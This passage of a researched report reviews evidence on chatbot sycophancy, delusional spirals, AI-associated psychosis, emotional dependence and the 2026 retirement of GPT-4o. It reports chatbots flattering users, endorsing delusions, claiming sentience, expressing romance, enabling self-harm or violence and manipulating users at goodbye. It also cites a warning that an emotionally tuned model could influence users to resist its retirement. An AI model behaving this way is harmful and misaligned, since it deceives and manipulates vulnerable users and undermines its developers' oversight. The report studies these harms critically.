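| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Her only mistake is assuming that the replies are a fair sample. Her arithmetic is right at every step, and if she had read 12 headlines at random and all of them pointed towards danger, she would have good reason to be nearly certain.

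To reach 99%, she needs 12 more replies pointing to danger than to safety. Only 40% of an honest chatbot's replies point to danger, so the chance of ever getting 12 ahead is (0.4/0.6)^12, or about 0.8%. A sycophantic chatbot's replies follow the opinions she voices, so as her belief rises, she voices it more often and gets more confirmation.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π, the probability that the chatbot flatters the user in a given round, in steps of 0.1. Even at π = 0.1, significantly more users became catastrophically deluded than with an honest chatbot. At π = 1, half of users did. They also tested a chatbot that made up facts at random rather than to please the user. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level, so flattery did harm beyond that of the false statements.

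### Truthful replies and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues tested whether stopping a chatbot from making things up would prevent delusional spirals. Their chatbot could report only true facts but could choose which one to report. Spirals became less common, but sycophancy still caused them, even at a rate (π) of 0.1.

In a single round, if vaccines are safe, the chance that at least one of the two headlines suggests danger is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When the user voices her worry, a truthful but flattering chatbot can therefore support it 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a chatbot that picks a headline at random. When she says that vaccines are safe, the flattering chatbot can support that 84% of the time, which is why she is more likely to end up believing the truth than with a chatbot that invents its facts.

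The other remedy is to warn users. In the model, a forewarned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but she has to estimate how often this one is sycophantic (π) during the conversation. The warning helped a great deal, lowering the rate of catastrophic spirals at every level of π, but the rate stayed above the baseline for an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards because a chatbot that agrees with everything is easier to recognize as sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, which is close to that turning point.

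Oddly, when the two remedies were combined, the truthful flatterer was more effective against a forewarned user than the one that made things up, probably because well-chosen facts look more like honest reporting. These results suggest that the considerable effort companies put into reducing false statements would help with delusions but leave part of the problem in place.

The model leaves out much, including other people the user could talk to and other sources of news. The user also starts out 50% confident, which is reasonable for a vague worry but not for the idea that she has broken the world's encryption. If she started at one in 1,000, she would at first voice that idea in only one round in 1,000, and replies supporting it would have to outnumber replies against it by 29 instead of 12 to convince her. Brooks arrived at his belief through a series of smaller ones, each fairly plausible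 given the one before, and a model with one fixed question can't represent that.

Chandra and colleagues use a model of an ideal Bayesian user to show that a flattering chatbot can lead someone into a false belief without any illness or faulty logic on her part. The model can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how robust we can expect people to be, which is too strong in one respect, since a stubborn person who ignores whatever a chatbot writes is safer than a Bayesian who takes it seriously.

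### The chats of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the chats of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Jared Moore, one of its authors, is the Stanford computer scientist who had read Brooks's transcript. Some participants answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which Brooks helps run, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

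The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean works out to about 82, so some must have been much longer.

The researchers read samples and drew up a list of 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. There was too much text to label by hand, so they used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score every message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

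When the researchers checked a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement was much lower for some codes, including only 0.08 for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Gemini also flagged 133 messages for violent thoughts, but two researchers read them and confirmed only 82. They checked every flagged message about suicide or violence this way, so false alarms do not inflate those counts.

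The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories about faster-than-light travel. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and AI sentience was a major topic in nine logs.

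Many users also expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, though the paper gives the number as all 19 in one passage and 15 in another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed users to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, but encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in 33% of cases according to one passage in the paper and 17% according to another. The 17% figure is probably an error, because it matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

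Moore and colleagues' finding most relevant to slow harm is that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This estimate accounts for how far into the conversation the message came. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations.

This might mean that affection keeps people talking, that people who would talk for hours anyway eventually bring up love, or that loneliness leads to both. Outside researchers with 19 logs cannot tell which, but a company could find out with an A/B test that gives random groups of users more or less affectionate versions of the chatbot.

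The sample also limits what the percentages mean, because the researchers chose logs that contained delusions. They had no comparison group of people who had chatted just as much and stayed well, so it is impossible to know whether 37.5% is an unusual rate of grandiose flattery or typical of GPT-4o. People who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to answer a survey about harm, so the study probably misses some of the worst current cases. The study is much better evidence of how these conversations go. A single log is enough to show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion for weeks, and 19 logs with the same themes make it unlikely that Brooks's conversation was an isolated case.

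### Giving the same conversations to newer models

Most of the chats in these logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 18 of the users to test whether other models would do better.

They selected passages of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown a particular behaviour. This gave 677 conversation histories, 589 of them distinct, since one passage can serve for several behaviours. At each of the user's messages, the model under test receives the real transcript up to that point and writes the next reply. The test then moves on to the user's next message with the original transcript, not the new reply, so the model always takes over a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray. GPT-5.1 scores the replies for 16 behaviours:

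- **Sycophancy:** praising the user, repeating the user's views back, attributing grand significance, dismissing counter-evidence, and claiming that others admire the user.
- **Delusion:** endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and talking about awakening or similar metaphysical themes.
- **Relationship:** expressing friendship, expressing romantic interest, and claiming a unique bond.
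- **Harm:** enabling self-harm, enabling violence, discouraging self-harm, and discouraging violence.

The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of these behaviours. A high figure is good only in the last column.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
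| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |

Every model looks better than the original chatbots in the first three columns, but part of the apparent improvement comes from how the researchers chose the passages. They picked ones that contained the behaviour, so almost any second attempt would show less of it. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its rate of endorsing delusions fell by more than half in the test. The original chatbots may also have had memories of earlier chats and other instructions that the test leaves out, so Moore and colleagues think their results may understate the problem in real use.

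It is fairer to compare newer models with GPT-4o's second attempt. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did clearly better, with a combined rate of 15.6% for the four delusional behaviours, against 50.3% for GPT-4o. But no model avoided all the harmful behaviours. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%, so on this measure OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. A test like this could have caught the decline, but nobody could have built this one in 2024, because it depends on chats that users began donating in September 2025.

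Larger models were not reliably safer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the relationship behaviours about twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5. Extra reasoning before each reply made little difference to GPT-5.4. In one example, a user of a large Qwen model wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". The model's reasoning included a reminder not to claim sentience, but it then classed the exchange as role play and, on that basis, the model replied as a being born for this mission.

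The sycophancy scores also need careful interpretation. One reply that counted fully as sycophantic praise congratulated a user on being 30 days sober, which most people would call kind. Qwen3.5-9B, the least sycophantic model tested, rarely discouraged self-harm. A company that trained a chatbot only to avoid flattery could make it colder towards users without improving how it responds in a crisis.

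To study the effect of length, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies with no extra messages, and in 41.1% with 350. To check whether the model was just copying the earlier chatbot, they adjusted for how often a behaviour had already appeared. Each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6. The comparison is imperfect because only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, and those may differ in other ways. Still, these results from real chats support what OpenAI had acknowledged about its safeguards in long exchanges. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* likewise argues that risk builds up over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point.

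### Patients in psychiatric care

Researchers cannot establish from chat logs whether a user was ill. Medical records are better evidence of illness, but they usually contain little of what the chatbot wrote.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the professor who leads the group, called this "the tip of the iceberg", since the search could find only what staff had happened to write down. The records also described 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

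In a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (7 October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. That is 0.013% of the total, a figure more likely to be too low than too high because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots.

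Of the 28 cases, 17 involved a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. They also report that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the period they searched fell after that date, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

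Individual case reports give more detail, and each comes with a rival explanation.

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode to drugs.
- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it, starting three months before she reached hospital. She also arrived with a fever, a fast pulse and fluctuating confusion, so her doctors looked for a physical illness too.
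- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He was already taking medication for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot.

### The term "AI psychosis"

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a description of timing, for cases in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse during heavy chatbot use. "Psychosis" usually covers hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, but many of the people in press reports had only a false belief. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions".

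Even "delusion" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Brooks gave up his belief soon after another chatbot contradicted it. Soelberg held his beliefs for months, and they fit the definition much better. The press uses one term for both men, which makes it easy to assume they had the same condition.

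### Cause, accelerant or symptom

The best argument that chatbots can cause psychosis is that some people fall ill after heavy use with no earlier signs of mental illness. Bergson and colleagues judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in three of their 28 patients who had previously been healthy. Three is a small number, and a doctor reading old notes cannot rule out an illness that was just beginning. Chandra and colleagues' model adds a possible mechanism that requires no prior vulnerability, but it deals with a false belief about vaccines, which is very different from psychosis.

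A more cautious view is that chatbots hasten or worsen an illness that a person already has or is prone to. Østergaard argues that chatbots tend to validate whatever users believe, which is dangerous for someone who has a delusion or is developing one. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026), Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which a user's vulnerability and pattern of use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The Vanderbilt records fit this view best. Bergson and colleagues classed 18 of the 28 patients as cases in which the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point. But the category was defined as worsening, so the count reflects doctors' impressions that chatbots made patients worse. It doesn't prove that they did, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared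 without a chatbot.

Sceptics can reply that people who are already falling ill take up chatbots as they might any other absorbing solitary activity. In the case of the 19-year-old, the coded messages came before the evenings with the chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, place the phenomenon in a longer history of delusions that drew on the media of their day. As early as 1919, psychiatric literature described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. The Vanderbilt study also contains good evidence for this view. Besides the 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen their psychosis, another 28 had worked AI into their delusions without any documented chatbot use.

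The historical comparison is weak in one respect, because an imagined machine never wrote back, whereas ChatGPT helped Brooks build his theory. Bergson and colleagues had a category for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user in this way, but they put none of their patients in it. They may have missed such cases because doctors' notes rarely include the chat.

The three explanations can each be true of different people, but the one with the most support so far is that chatbots worsen an existing illness. That alone would make chatbots a serious problem, because a patient is harmed if a chatbot prolongs a treatable episode or persuades them to distrust their doctors.

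Population figures could in principle help show whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would have stayed well, which should raise the total number who fall ill, or only hasten it, which should bring first episodes forward while leaving the lifetime total about the same. But 28 recorded cases among more than 200,000 patients in over three years are too few to stand out from normal variation. Researchers will probably have to compare each patient's dated chats with their medical history to see whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. Østergaard's research plan starts with case reports that clinicians write with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

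## Emotional dependence and the retirement of GPT-4o

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other relationships or to cause distress when the chatbot is withdrawn. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, a safety report published in August 2024, raised the possibility after early testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know how such effects might develop over time. It wrote that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It also wrote that a chatbot that remembers its users could encourage dependence.

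GPT-4o had already been in ChatGPT for about three months. Under the rules described in the report, OpenAI would hold back a model that scored as high risk in any of four categories: cybersecurity, biological and other such weapons, persuasion, and acting autonomously. Emotional reliance came under "societal impacts", which had no score or threshold, so no level of it would stop a release under those rules. OpenAI promised to study it further.

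### The trial with MIT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in March 2025. One of them, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes a randomised trial in which participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned personal topics, such as what the person was most grateful for, non-personal topics, such as how history shaped technology, or a free choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

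Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence (including distress at separation from the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). The table gives the main differences at the end of the study, adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent talking. A plus sign means a worse result.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
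|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5. Voice and topic were assigned at random, but the figures for them are adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with it, against 4.35 minutes for text, so the adjustment leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking longer. The advantages of voice also faded with heavier use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

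The results for time spent talking are only correlations, because participants chose how long. Those who talked longest ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but people whose month was going badly might also have turned to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start cannot rule out this possibility.

Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across all groups. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any attachment formed in that week counted as part of the baseline.

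Among heavier users, those assigned non-personal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework. A company that monitored only intimate conversations might miss people who come to rely on a chatbot for practical decisions.

The heaviest user in the trial averaged 27.65 minutes a day, whereas Allan Brooks and Adam spent hours a day on ChatGPT. The trial is useful evidence about light use over a month, but it covered nobody whose use resembled theirs. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, according to Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

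### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, so that nobody had to read the conversations. Steven Adler later ran classifiers from this research on part of Brooks's transcript.

The most detailed results cover about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' emotional language stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in these people's lives caused the increase.

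An average over all users would hide this group. These data cannot show how large the group is because the researchers picked heavy voice users. OpenAI later published an estimate of how many users show heightened attachment.

In November 2024 the researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, some heavy users and others chosen at random. Both groups appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress about such changes. OpenAI therefore had some warning, nine months before it removed GPT-4o, that replacing a model could upset people.

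### Later trials

The best evidence since then on how attachment develops comes from trials at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. While a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a vector, v, that pushes these numbers in the direction associated with seeking a relationship, and added a chosen amount of it:

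new activation = original activation + λ × v

At λ = −1 the model avoids a relationship, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at +1 it seeks one most strongly. λ can be adjusted by degrees, like a drug dose, and users cannot override it as easily as written instructions. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28, on the relationship-seeking side.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, and by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But the warm versions produced more separation distress, which the researchers measured by how sad people felt when the conversations ended. This distress was about 6 points higher on average and grew faster over the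 month. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

So people grew more attached to a chatbot they enjoyed less. They also felt less understood by it over time. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health, and warn that people's early ratings overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot later. A company that trains a model on reactions to single replies will likewise overestimate how much people will like the model later.

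The study compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so the 6-point difference doesn't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. Sadness at the end of a four-week study is also much milder than the distress in the lawsuits. Still, because participants were randomly assigned, the study is strong evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become.

Other trials found either no effect on loneliness or some benefit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had 183 people either talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but that is a correlation within the chatbot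 group. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI was no better at reducing loneliness than writing in the journal.

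The clearest benefit came from a structured programme. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 students to a 12-week AI support programme, group therapy or a waiting list. The AI programme reduced anxiety and raised well-being more than either alternative, and the advantage remained three months later. This is good evidence that talking to an AI can help, though a programme with a fixed purpose and length is quite different from an open-ended friendship with ChatGPT. Older people may benefit too. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* cites a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months, but the study did not assign them to use it.

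*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But someone who is losing friends may both feel worse and keep talking to a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for the loss of 63% of their sample, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right.

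*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, concludes that dependence-like harm is documented in some groups, but nobody has measured it as a causal effect across the population. That seems fair, because the trials that can establish cause last weeks and involve minutes of use a day. Researchers could hardly assign lonely people to hours of intimate chatbot conversation every day for a year, so trials may never cover the most serious cases.

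### From Replika to the first removal of GPT-4o

People who depend on a chatbot can grieve when it is taken away, which complicates removal as a remedy for dependence. In 2023 Replika removed its erotic role-play features, and many users reacted as though their companion had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises research that describes grief, betrayal and users left "distraught". When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others mourned it as a death. These accounts include no measurements of how users' mental health changed, so we can't tell from the Replika precedent how many people became ill, how many recovered quickly or whether some were eventually better off.

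On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, and most users lost access to GPT-4o. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o.

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. One user, whose companion was named Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional called losing GPT-4o without notice a "huge blow to business". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had "cried all morning" and asked for the option to choose the earlier model again.

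Posts that mentioned losing choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change, and that a slower or optional change might have avoided it. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write differently in public when they are trying to change a company's mind.

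OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. In April, users had complained that ChatGPT flattered people too much, yet the model users wanted back in August was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Wu notes that OpenAI itself listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If that was right, the company had restored the model that carried more of this risk, at the request of the people most attached to it.

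The returned model was also not quite the same product. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This makes sense as a safety measure because it targets the riskiest conversations and leaves the rest alone. But it also meant that a dependent user could lose the familiar model when they most wanted it.

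### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. According to OpenAI, newer models had better personalities and more support for creative work, and users could choose a "Friendly" style or adjust the warmth. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

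These are product reasons, and the announcement did not mention emotional dependence, though it acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users. It would therefore be wrong to call the retirement a safety recall, even if safety played a part in private. OpenAI also tried to give GPT-4o's successors its warmth, which would make the change easier but might preserve some of what people had become dependent on.

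The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. OpenAI did not say how many users it was counting. If the total was close to the 700 million weekly users of August 2025, 0.1% would be about 700,000 people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day. Most free users could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among people with access must have been higher. The percentage also does not distinguish brief uses, such as tidying up an email, from conversations that lasted all evening.

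Users objected to the retirement for reasons beyond grief. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with a smaller OpenAI model. People argued that they had built up something of value over a long period, that the replacements were inadequate and that OpenAI's decisions were unreasonable. The posts are a good guide to these arguments, but a hashtag campaign attracts people who want the model kept, so they don't reliably show what most users thought.

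Wu compares the retirement with ordinary software practice. When developers plan to remove a feature that other programs depend on, they are supposed to mark it as outdated first, give timely warning and explain what to use instead. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice for a model that had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default.

Some users tried to keep GPT-4o by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported three days before the retirement in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI removed the continually updated version that matched the one in ChatGPT on 17 February, and the latest fixed copy dated from November 2024. A home-made companion might therefore have sounded wrong to its owner. It might also have lacked ChatGPT's crisis messages and monitoring, in which case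 the retirement would have moved some attached users to a product with fewer protections.

### When users defend the product that may be harming them

Losing a model hurts users who are attached to it, which gives them a reason to oppose its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to fight its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" was harsher in November 2025, calling GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and writing that he hoped "it dies soon".

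The events of August partly support the warning. OpenAI had just called its new model an improvement, but it reversed part of the change within days after users, including paying customers, asked it to. The complaints came largely from people who wanted more of the product, and anyone it was slowly harming might not have complained.

But opposition is weak evidence of dependence. People often complain when companies discontinue products, and a writer who relies on one model for their work has an ordinary reason to be upset. Some of the users who said GPT-4o helped their anxiety may have been right, given what Shoshani and colleagues found with a structured programme. If a company treats every defence of a model as a symptom of dependence, users have no way to give it evidence in the model's favour.

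Telling these users apart would require finding out how they were doing months later. Lai and Wu studied public posts, which can't show whether the people who grieved in August had recovered, found more human company or got worse by Christmas. The return of GPT-4o gave people about six more months, in which they could adapt but also become attached.

### What a gradual withdrawal would need

A company could first close the old model to new users, so that nobody else becomes attached while it prepares existing users for the retirement. It would then need to identify which existing users were likely to struggle with the loss. Time spent with the model is a rough guide, and classifiers like those in the OpenAI and MIT research could improve on it, though many people would object to a company scoring their private conversations for signs of love or loneliness.

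A chatbot's manner could change in steps. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might become more emotionally distant as someone uses it more, and encourage that person to spend time with others. Kirk and colleagues' method makes small changes in warmth technically possible, and their participants found the colder versions slightly more engaging as the weeks passed. But separation distress rose with every version as the end approached, so a cooler tone would probably not remove the pain of losing access. Users would also need to know about the change and have some control over its pace. A companion that became cold without explanation could feel much like the Replika change of 2023.

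Developers need to plan how they retire a model. Lai suggests archives of old conversations, optional access to older models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Carrying a persona over may be kind, but it could also preserve the user's dependence, so it is better suited to users who like a certain style than to those who have stopped seeing friends. The chatbot must also let people leave. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt.

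Some users will need help from people. The UBC trial suggests that even daily texts with a stranger can relieve loneliness more than a supportive chatbot can. A few users may be in danger, and a helpline link on the last day would do little to protect them. Sewell Setzer died soon after his parents took away his phone, which is one reason for caution. Character.AI faced the same difficulty when it ended open-ended chat for minors.

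In January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice of the retirement and offered friendlier settings on newer models. Its announcement didn't mention phasing the model out gradually or supporting people who had become attached to it. None of these studies compared a sudden withdrawal with a slow one, so we can't tell from them whether two weeks was too short.

A company could make that comparison by withdrawing a model from randomly chosen groups at different times and asking every group the same questions about mood, sleep and contact with others. It could use the answers of people who still had the model to estimate how the others would have felt without the change. Phang and colleagues write that people should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and take part only by choice. The most attached users might well refuse, and a trial without them would probably make withdrawal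 look easier than it is.

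## What the companies could measure, and what tests miss

Outside researchers have had to work from donated chats, hospital notes and public posts, but OpenAI has its users' conversations. On 27 October 2025, the company published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious mental health problems, 13 days after Altman wrote that it had mitigated such problems.

### Shares of users and numbers of people

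OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate as a share of ChatGPT's weekly users. There were about 800 million of them that autumn, so even very small percentages represent many people.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
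| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several of these signs, so they can't be added up.

OpenAI's guide to mental health conversations also covers milder signs, such as an isolated delusion, but the first estimate counts only possible emergencies. It might not have included Allan Brooks, whose therapist did not think he was psychotic. For attachment, the guide covers people who seem to be bonding with ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence.

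OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The signs are so rare that even a tiny rate of false alarms can distort the total. In an invented example, 500 of a million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A classifier finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 users. It reports 700 people, or 0.07%, when the true rate is 0.05%. If its false alarm rate doubled from 0.03% to 0.06%, the estimate would rise to 0.1% with no change in anyone's health.

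A weekly share also doesn't show how long people's symptoms last. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The true total is presumably in between. For slow harm, it matters a lot whether these are brief crises or the same people getting worse for months.

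The three figures don't show whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal for other reasons, and some of them will turn to it because they are unwell. The figures would look the same if ChatGPT had caused a tenth of the crises or none. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would have to compare similar people who used different versions of ChatGPT or used it to different degrees, and its post includes no such comparison.

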